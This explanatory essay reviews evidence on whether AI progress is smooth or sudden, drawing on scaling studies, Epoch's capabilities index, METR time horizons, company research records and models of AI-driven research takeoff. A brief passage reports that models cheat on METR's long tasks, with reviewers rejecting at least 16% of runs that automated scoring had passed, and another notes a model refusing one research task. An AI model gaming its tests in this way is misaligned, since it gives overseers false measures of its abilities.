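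Within a training run, the probability that the model gave to the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. For most of training, copies were saved every 1,000 steps in a run of 143,000, so a jump between two of them took less than 1% of the run. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. Baherwani and colleagues inserted some of the patterns from just after a jump into the copy saved just before it, which recovered most of the missing performance on several tasks. The earlier copy could already do most of what those tasks required, but it was drawing on the wrong parts of the text.

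This resembles Yudkowsky's bridge, but Christiano also expects this kind of jump within individual projects. The finding does not settle their dispute, because the tasks are tiny and the ability appears in at least one run at nearly every model size.

Other abilities develop gradually, and researchers can't yet predict which will appear suddenly. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that language models build up their internal representation of numbers smoothly. Separate models trained only on addition also improved smoothly on nine-digit sums. On three-digit sums, which seem easier, one model improved suddenly, while another trained with the same method never generalized to new problems. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) proposes that models learn a feature suddenly when they can pick it up from individual words, and gradually when they must combine information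 from several. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Baherwani and colleagues, in which sudden changes came from learning to connect distant tokens.

One way around the problem is to look inside the model for an early sign. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when small models would acquire an ability by tracking the formation of an internal mechanism the ability needs. To check for false alarms, Howe also built models that could never acquire the ability. In one artificial language, the mechanism was useful for another purpose, and the simple version of the sign gave a false alarm in all ten models that could not acquire the ability. A stricter version gave no false alarms and predicted exactly the order in which the other runs acquired it. The method is promising, but it required knowing in advance which ability to look for and which mechanism it depends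 on.

Sudden learning during a training run need not produce a sudden change from one product to the next. Baherwani and colleagues designed an artificial task in which a model had to learn sixteen separate rules, and its overall loss fell in a series of drops, one for each rule. Ordinary text may contain a great many small skills like these. If a model learns each one abruptly but at a different time, its total loss will still fall smoothly. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that if a little extra training can add an ability, tests of a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one.

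### The same model with different luck

Most published scaling curves rely on one training run for each model size. The random seed, a number the researcher chooses, determines the network's random starting values and the order of the training examples. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested how much the seed matters by training small models on addition with 200 different seeds for each size. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers.

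At many model sizes, the runs either mostly succeeded or mostly failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure based on loss, so the scoring rule had not caused the split.

Suppose the chance of a successful run rises smoothly with model size, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes. Even so, a developer who trains one model of each size will see failures followed only by successes 57% of the time, which looks like a sudden jump. About 41% of the time, a larger model will fail after a smaller one has succeeded, and the developer may wrongly conclude that extra size does harm.

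Zhao and colleagues then tried a real language model, the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of each with random numbers, and retrained them on a mixture of 90% news articles and 10% questions from MMLU. Some copies scored near zero because they didn't produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions. Others scored 25%, the level of guessing, or somewhat more. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored at least 25%. The smaller copies differed mostly in whether they had learned the answer format. Learning a format suddenly is less alarming than learning biology suddenly, but a chart of MMLU scores would not distinguish between the two.

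In the addition experiment, success became possible quite abruptly, when models reached three layers, but it became the usual outcome only at larger sizes. A few lucky successes among many small models could therefore be an early warning that larger ones will succeed reliably. A developer who trained only one model of each size would usually miss it. Repeating runs takes little compute for toy models, but no one will train a frontier model 80 times.

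### Predicting scores from loss

If loss is predictable and scores depend on loss, a forecaster should be able to predict a model's loss and then use it to predict the model's scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) tested the second step on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them, or 39%, showed a simple, steady relationship between loss and score. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, varied erratically, followed no trend or jumped suddenly.

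Small changes in a study could also change the result. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one research group's models but followed a clean curve in another's. The groups' methods differed in several ways, including the number of answer options. On another test, one group found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Some of the 61% may therefore reflect weak experiments more than unpredictable models. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods could overcome the problem.

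Accuracy is hard to forecast partly because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40%. It answers correctly if the three wrong options have 20% each, but incorrectly if one of them has 45%. A forecast can therefore predict the right option's probability perfectly and still get the score wrong.

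Forecasting methods have improved since. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict how other models' scores would develop from their losses on individual tokens and their scores so far. Its mean error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, 44% lower than with the usual curves. It was less reliable at ranking competing designs by their final performance, which it did correctly 76.6% of the time. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted separate curves for each of 17 tasks to predict loss on the right answers from compute, and accuracy from that loss. For a model larger than those used to fit the curves, it predicted an overall score of 0.3837 on a collection of benchmark tasks, and the actual score was 0.3865.

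These successes are compatible with the finding that most tasks are irregular. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel in an overall score, and the neural network was given each model's performance so far. These advantages are missing when forecasting a task on which every model so far has scored at chance. The second forecast was also for a model with only about 1/250 of GPT-3's compute.

Predictions for frontier models are harder because companies change more than the size of their models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that better scoring rules reduce the irregularity without eliminating it, and reports that loss tracks ability very well as long as the training data stays the same. In practice, the data rarely stays the same, and *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found, in controlled experiments on one task, that the mix of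 training data determined which stages of learning a model went through and when. Companies also train models further after the main run, for example to follow instructions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this can change scores substantially without changing the compute used for the main run.

### What a forecaster can use

A smoothly changing quantity helps forecast a sudden ability only if the forecaster can measure it beforehand and knows how it relates to the ability. The ten-step example is easy because it states the chance of success on each step. For addition, a researcher can measure that chance by checking each digit. For a mathematical proof, it is much less clear what to count, since a proof with one false step may need a small repair or may be worthless.

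Longer tasks also require more precise forecasts. If a task has a hundred independent steps and every one must be right, a model that succeeds on 99% of steps finishes the task 37% of the time. At 99.5% it finishes 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. Underestimating the success rate per step by half a percentage point can therefore lead a forecaster to predict that a model will usually fail when it will usually succeed. In real tasks the steps are not independent, because a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake, and the forecaster has to estimate that effect too.

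Changing the scoring rule can remove the jump from the chart, but users may still experience one. Someone who needs a correct sum gains nothing from an answer with four of its five digits right, and many useful tasks are all-or-nothing in this way. A program that almost runs or a break-in that almost succeeds has little effect. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the best measure may depend on what people want, and they knew of no research on whether human judgments of quality have thresholds. Brooks's argument depends on visible abilities, because people get used to what machines do for them rather than to the loss a developer measures.

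Outsiders often can't measure the smooth quantity. Schaeffer and colleagues could not rescore the answers of PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, three of the models in the original claims, because the companies kept them private. A developer has better access but still has to decide what to test. Wei and colleagues noted that models can do tasks that nobody explicitly included in their training, and that the full range of these tasks is probably unknown. If nobody has tested an ability, forecasters have no measurements of it to extrapolate, even if the model is improving smoothly.

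## Whether progress at the frontier has been smooth

Companies change more than size from one frontier model to the next, so experiments on size can't establish how smoothly the best models have improved. Researchers track the frontier mainly with METR's time horizon and an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years. On the broad exam MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, as Lee explains, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Anyone who followed only MMLU would think that progress nearly stopped after GPT-4.

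Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this problem by putting old and new benchmarks on one scale. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out, gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The number α is the benchmark's slope. It is large when the tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then carries a model past most of them at once.

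Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark. A newer model scores 88% on that benchmark and 50% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. By the formula, a score of 88% means that ability exceeds difficulty by 2 units, so the newer model is 2 units better than the old one and the hard benchmark is 2 units harder than the easy one. A third model that scores 88% on the hard benchmark is therefore 4 units better than the old model, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

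Epoch's researchers took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched them. Only differences between abilities and difficulties matter, so they set the difficulty of one old test, WinoGrande, to zero. The calculation doesn't use release dates or compute. Even so, the best models' estimated abilities rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

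The scale depends on which benchmarks happen to exist. Mathematics and reasoning probably carry too much weight, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would count its tasks twice. A weighted average of dozens of tests will also look smoother than most of the individual tests.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

According to a review on emptysqua.re, the people METR times on its tasks earn extra for speed or success, and METR sets each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The average excludes people who give up, answer wrongly or take more than eight hours, which probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

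METR then fits a curve to each AI model's successes and failures. If h is the model's 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the curve is

odds of success = (h / t)^β

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Take a model with a horizon of twelve hours and a β of 1. On twelve-hour tasks its odds are even. On three-hour tasks they are four to one, which is 80%, and on 48-hour tasks they are one to four. This is why the 80% horizon is often about a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR found that the two have grown at very similar rates, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

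The estimates become less reliable as models improve, because METR has few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) revised its task set and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them and had to estimate the rest. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like eight or twenty. METR later lowered it to twelve after finding a mistake in its calculation. Models also cheat, and Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the automatic scoring had passed.

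The January revision also changed the apparent speed of progress, although the models were the same. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Yearly growth, revised tasks |
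|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Growth since 2024 could be from about tenfold to seventeenfold a year, depending on which of two reasonable sets of tasks one uses. But with either set, growth is faster when measured from a later starting date.

### A faster pace from 2024

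To check whether the pace of progress had changed, Epoch's researchers fitted one straight line to the best models' scores before some date and another to the scores after it, and had a computer choose the date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that the pace changed in April 2024. Scores had been rising by 0.352 units a year and then rose by 0.689, almost twice as fast.

This result would be weak evidence by itself. When the researchers ran their method on simulated data with a constant pace, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time. The change in the real data was 1.95-fold, just short of the twofold threshold they had chosen for an acceleration.

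METR had noticed something similar, though. In 2024, the doubling time of the time horizon seemed to fall from about seven months to about four. A seven-month doubling time means growth of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 times a year, while a four-month one means growth of 2^3, or 8 times a year. To compare the two measures, Epoch's researchers found a formula that converts index scores into time horizons:

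horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

It gives time horizons of just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5, both close to METR's figures. It gives doubling times of 6.4 months for the slope before the break and 3.3 months for the slope after it.

The agreement between these measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because they overlap. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania quotes a critic who cited METR's chart, Epoch's index and RE-Bench as various metrics that all show exponential growth. But METR's tasks include RE-Bench, and Epoch's index also relies heavily on code and mathematics. The faster pace could easily have faded, but it continued for two more years, which is better evidence of a lasting change.

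#### Were reasoning models a jump?

The obvious explanation is reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, and every model that later advanced the frontier in Epoch's data was a reasoning model. The estimated date of the break, April 2024, is five months before that release, but with so few frontier models the estimate could easily be wrong by several months.

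Whether reasoning models were a discontinuity depends on how large the first step was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of June 2024 on Epoch's list, had an ability of 1.81. Three months later, o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released with o1-preview, scored 2.16. The difference of 0.35 is almost exactly one year of progress at the earlier rate. Gaining a year in one step is unusual, but it is far less than the many years that a discontinuity requires.

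Progress didn't return to the old rate afterward. GPT-5 scored 2.65 in August 2025, up 0.49 from eleven months earlier, or about 0.53 a year. So the record looks like a modest step followed by progress at about one and a half times the old rate. The step may account for part of the near-doubling that Epoch measured.

Anthropic's models have prompted a similar disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied partly on the company's own version of the index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. The public models alone would fit a single step at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a step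 at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. The difference matters for a forecast because a steeper slope, unlike a one-time step, keeps adding to progress. The chart covers only one company, which was partly catching up with its rivals, so it can't establish that the whole frontier sped up as much.

### The S-curve hypothesis

A smooth trend can still be about to end. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in February, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, that METR's data fit a leveling-off at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the 50% horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. An S-shaped curve rises faster and faster until its inflection point, then slows and approaches a ceiling. They put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, so by their estimate the slowdown had already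 begun.

Their curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in the horizon itself, while METR fitted its line to the horizon's logarithm, which gives equal percentage errors equal weight. Without the logarithm, a 10% error on a three-hour horizon counts far more than a tenfold error on GPT-2's two-second horizon. The comparison therefore favors whichever curve best fits the last few models.

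The fitted curve also implies a plateau at three to four hours, which later models have passed. An S-curve of this type reaches half its final height at the inflection point, and METR's estimates around that time were 94 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, from July. Claude Opus 4.5 was probably above the implied ceiling before the paper came out, with an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes on the old tasks, although the range began at 1 hour 50 minutes. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 began at five hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks of about 16 hours, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's November update puts GPT-6 Astra at about a working week.

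Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a system's horizon is its basic ability multiplied by a gain from reasoning, and each follows an S-curve. They estimated that basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the gain from reasoning would do so in June 2026. They proved that a product of several such curves looks roughly exponential as long as new ones keep starting, and flattens after the last. Steady growth would then depend on a series of breakthroughs, each arriving before gains from the previous one run out. This resembles Brooks's view of deep learning as an isolated event.

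Both inflection points are in the past, so each factor can at most double, and this model allows the horizon to grow less than fourfold after June 2026. Faisal gives METR's latest doubling time as 3.6 months, and at that pace the horizon would quadruple by about January 2027. There was no sign of flattening in November. However, if growth continues, a defender of the model can say that another breakthrough has arrived, since the model has no criterion, set in advance, for what counts as one.

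Ge and colleagues said they were trying to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they also called continued exponential growth plausible. They have a good point about fragility, because an S-curve at 5% of its ceiling is only 5% below the exponential it started on, and METR's error bars would hide that difference completely. The smooth record so far is therefore no evidence about where a ceiling might be, just as sales figures in 2005 could not have shown when iPod storage would stop doubling.

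### How one benchmark can leap

The fastest recent rise came on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup, according to the foundation, as quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

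As with FrontierMath, a steady rise in the odds of success can look like a leap in percentage points, and how sharp the leap is depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. The table uses Epoch's formula to give scores on two imaginary benchmarks for a model whose ability rises by 0.2 units from each row to the next, which takes about three and a half months at the pace since 2024:

| Ability minus difficulty | Score if all tasks are about equally hard (α = 12) | Score if difficulty varies widely (α = 2) |
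|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1% | 31% |
| −0.2 | 8% | 40% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +0.2 | 92% | 60% |
| +0.4 | 99% | 69% |

On the benchmark with similar tasks, the score rises from 8% to 92% in seven months. A slope of 12 would also take a model from 1% to about 70% in eight months, as happened on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3. The foundation's benchmark may not have that slope, and companies may have worked on this kind of problem once the test was public. GPT-6.2 Astra gained thirty points from a different setup, so the software around a model can also produce part of a leap.

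The broad index grew at a nearly steady pace. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's figures, says the company's own version of the index has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's estimate for growth since late 2024 was 14 points a year. The published index uses larger units than the original paper. As a rule of thumb, about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so these rates imply a doubling every 3.7 and 4.3 months respectively, close to METR's latest figure of 3.6 months.

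The average moved steadily while one ability it might include went from almost nothing to nearly complete. The average is the better guide for forecasting AI in general, but a poor one for forecasting a particular ability, such as breaking into a bank's computers, because that ability may jump as ARC-AGI-3 scores did.

### Minutes at work, hours on the benchmark

Benchmark scores could also be rising smoothly without being a good guide to real work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compared METR's trend with records that AI companies had begun to publish about their own research. He found that AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, at 80% success. Estimates derived from the index and METR's data were 41 and 33 times as long, and the *AI 2027* scenario's estimate was more than a hundred times too high.

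The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faults in the tools. Google published a chart for only one period, with the release of its Gemini Argon model, so nobody can tell from it how fast the nine minutes is growing. OpenAI has published much more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of tasks that its agents completed on their own, grouped by how long the work would take a person. METR's curve turns those shares into approximate horizons, if each group stands for tasks of its middle length:

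| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Approximate 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Approximate 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizons are rough estimates, especially at 80% success, where rounding in the published percentages alone could move them by several minutes. But they support Naam on the main facts. Inside OpenAI, AI does seem to work reliably only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes, and that limit barely moved in seven months, when at METR's pace it would have almost quadrupled. At 50% success, however, the horizon is over two hours and doubled about every five months. That growth is slower than on METR's benchmark but still exponential, so Naam's claim that the charts are wrong is much stronger for reliable work than for work that succeeds half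 the time.

The widening gap between the two horizons suggests that length is no longer the main reason agents fail on short tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Unclear instructions would have a similar effect. If 15% of assignments are impossible as written, an agent must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which means odds of sixteen to one instead of four to one. On METR's curve with a β of 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon on clear tasks would reach 80% overall only on fifteen-minute tasks, compared with one-hour tasks if every assignment were possible.

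#### Expert speed and the choice of tasks

Part of the gap comes from differences in expertise among the people whose times the figures use. An expert in a task's field could be up to ten times faster than the people METR times, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher sixteen minutes might take one of METR's testers as long as 2 hours 40 minutes. With the full tenfold correction, Naam's gaps shrink from 33 and 41 times to about 3 and 4 times, and the remaining gaps equal six or seven months of progress at METR's latest pace. But ten is the top of the range, and Naam, who knew about the correction, considered it too small to close the gap.

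His benchmark figures are also mostly extrapolations. The 80% horizon he uses for OpenAI's models is almost nine hours, while METR's preview of Mythos in the spring measured about three. The extrapolation isn't unreasonable, because newer models are better. Todd had used Anthropic's index in the same way to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which roughly matches METR's finding of about a working week.

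The choice of tasks is harder to correct for. Drawing on a list in METR's own paper, Witkin writes in *Against the METR graph* that all of METR's tasks have answers a computer can check, none involve working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that the group of people METR timed was small and unrepresentative, and concludes that it is hard to say what, if anything, we can learn from the benchmark. That conclusion goes too far, since models that do better on METR's tasks also do better at OpenAI, though by a smaller margin.

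OpenAI's records have their own selection problems. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and the company warns that these choices may have changed as the models improved. The figures understate progress if researchers began assigning harder work, but overstate it if they learned which jobs agents are good at. Fortune (2026) noted that in an earlier report from September, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. That report's success charts also left out uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI.

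METR has since tried to include messier work. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. Models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The models also designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Forecasters can't extrapolate a trend from a result of zero, and models scored almost zero on ARC-AGI-3 eight months before one solved it.

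## Whether AI research done by AI would end gradual progress

The trends so far come from companies in which people direct the research. I. J. Good's "explosion" describes what happens when machines do the research themselves. A company uses its best model to write code, run experiments and suggest changes to the next model's training. If the model's help speeds up this work, the next model arrives sooner. That model is also better at research, so the one after it arrives sooner still. But the easy improvements run out and each further gain takes more work than the last, so progress speeds up only if the models get better at research faster than the research gets harder.

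*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, applies a standard economic model of innovation to this question. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, which by their estimate grew 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. With a fixed number of researchers, A grows at a rate proportional to A^e, where the exponent e measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1−e) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next three take:

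| Exponent e | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

In industries from farming to semiconductors, the exponent has been well below 1, so steady progress has required ever more researchers. Studies of AI software reach the same conclusion for research without the feedback that automation adds. Automation adds feedback because better algorithms also supply better researchers. Suppose the exponent is 0.5 with a fixed workforce, and doubling the workforce makes research 1.6 times as fast, which is an exponent of about 0.7. If AI does all the research and its useful labor grows in proportion to A, the two exponents add up to about 1.2. Because this is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before.

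Every machine in the sequence still arrives despite all of this, but in the last row of the table people have less time with each machine than with the one before.

### Fifteen months and then three

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives an example with numbers. The range of ability, F, runs from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Ability rises at the rate

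dF/dt = θ × 10^F × √(xK)

where K is a company's total compute, x is the share it spends on improving its models, and θ is a constant. The term 10^F is the feedback, since it makes a model at the top of the range ten times as productive a researcher as one at the bottom. Compute doubles every six months, but because of the square root, this only doubles the speed of research every twelve.

If the whole range takes 18 months, the first half takes about 15 and the second about 3. Solving the equation for each quarter shows how the time shrinks:

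| Part of the range | Time taken |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 11.0 months |
| Second quarter | 4.1 months |
| Third quarter | 1.9 months |
| Last quarter | 1.0 month |

If a company released a new model at every tenth of the range, the first would be its best model for six months, and the second-to-last for about ten days. At the top of the range, progress is 28 times as fast as at the start, because better AI researchers speed it up by a factor of 10 and extra compute by a further factor of 2.8. If compute grew but better AI did not speed up research, the first half of the range would take about 11 of the same 18 months and the second half about 7.

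This is close to what Christiano described, a takeoff that ends very fast but has weaker versions all the way through. But the numbers are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose the tenfold gain in productivity. The halfway point is also meaningful only within the model, as the point at which AI has become 3.2 times as productive a researcher as it was at the start.

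In the model, companies could slow this down only by cutting capability research drastically. A company that halves its spending on this research still gets through the range in 22 months, because it reaches each later stage with more compute. Gan calculates that a common rule in the companies' joint interest would stretch the period to 69 months. By the same formula, that would require cutting research from half of their compute to less than a tenth of one percent.

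### What decides the speed

A company can automate most of its research without speeding it up much. IFP, a US think tank, judges that there is good evidence of rapid progress toward full automation but much less understanding of how far it would accelerate AI progress. The main models of takeoff differ mostly on the size of that acceleration.

In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which builds on Cotra's, automation is gradual. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of the world's mental work to being able to do all of it. During that time, AI takes over a growing share of research on both algorithms and chips, which makes effective compute grow faster. The result depends most on how much more effective compute the last tasks require than the first fifth, and Davidson guessed about ten thousand times as much. If effective compute grew elevenfold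 a year, as estimated for language models, a ten-thousandfold increase would take just under four years before counting any help from AI, and a hundredfold increase would take just under two.

The AI Futures Project's model separates coding from research taste, meaning skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. AI first takes over the coding, which alone gives a limited speedup because people still decide what to try and the company still has to run the experiments. Then AI's taste improves, and each experiment teaches the company more. The crucial assumption is how quickly taste improves as AI gets better overall. If it improves quickly enough, each doubling of research speed comes sooner than the last, even with no other improvement. With Kokotajlo's inputs from August, this happened in 51% of simulations. The August version also includes the time needed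 to retrain an AI system before it benefits from a better algorithm, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

Skeptics doubt that more or better researchers would help much, because AI companies are limited by other things. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that the main limit is compute for experiments. It quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini who guessed that the program would go about five times faster with ten times the compute. If experiments take half of a project's time and nothing can shorten them, even instant thinking and coding would only double the project's speed.

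Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Tamay Besiroglu, who used to help run Epoch AI, told Patel in *AGI is still 30 years away* that talk of an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", even though farming, transport, law and finance also had to change. That argument seems stronger for the economy than for a laboratory, which can train a model without such wide changes.

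The skeptical view depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments, chips and human decisions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, concludes that each automated researcher would do roughly fifty times as much work a week as a human one, because AI works about ten times as fast and runs around the clock. But a company with these researchers wouldn't also have fifty times as many chips. If compute is the limit, the most valuable skill is getting the same answer from fewer experiments, which researchers can now measure.

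### How well AI chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, but a separate coding agent, the same one every time, ran the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with an average of about three on each task and a minimum of two. The models were compared with the best human attempt on each task.

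Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. It needed about 17 hours of computing to do what took the expert 40. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes the result. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's.

The efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025. Since then it has doubled every three months, with a range of 1.7 to 5 months. The quality of the models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no similar change in pace.

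Both can be true because results improve slowly with extra compute. If doubling the compute raises a score by only 5%, a model that scores about 10% higher needs only a quarter of the compute to match the old result. The faster trend is therefore good evidence that AI saves experiments, but much weaker evidence that AI finds things people would have missed.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, most of which combined published methods. The tasks may therefore not reward invention. The models were worse than the best people at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. On four tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method, as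 it often is in real research, and the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, that drop could be due to chance.

In Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures model, taste doubled about every 8 points on Epoch AI's index, while the recent TasteVal trend gives a doubling every 4.6 points. Using the TasteVal figure raises from 51% to 88% the share of simulations in which taste alone keeps shortening the doublings, and moves the median date for superintelligence about a year and a half earlier. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the skills they didn't measure, above all choosing which problems are worth solving, improve just as fast, and that one chip is a fair model of a data center.

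They ran the same exercise on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In that model, each extra point on the index has to raise AI's research output by about 17% for progress to sustain itself. The estimate from reported gains was about 9%, a much smaller shortfall than Naam's. That estimate left out research taste. With the TasteVal trend added, progress sustains itself across most of the plausible range. But this requires a laboratory in which AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. This is the strongest version of the argument that human organizations would slow progress, and it would weaken as companies hand more of the work to AI.

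### What sped up at Anthropic

TasteVal measures a skill on small problems, while METR tried to measure AI's effect on a whole company, Anthropic. Noahpinion reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's index is rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the 1.7-fold speedup from AI that Lifland and colleagues used.

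METR based this partly on what staff said. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model claimed to be about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff had claimed a sixfold gain. If the twelvefold gain applied to all their work, and research labor were the only limit, the company would be progressing far faster than it is. If it applied to only 45% of the work and the rest were unchanged, the overall speedup would be 1.7 times. On the same assumptions, a sixfold gain would produce a speedup of 1.6 times, and an infinite gain only 1.8. So even if the figure of 12 is accurate, it is little help in predicting future progress unless we know whether the unassisted share of the work is shrinking.

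The figure probably isn't accurate. In a separate survey in the spring, METR (2026) found that technical workers' median estimate of the speedup from AI was threefold, but they estimated that the value of their work increased by 1.4 to 2 times. In May, METR criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. The same objections apply to informal Slack polls.

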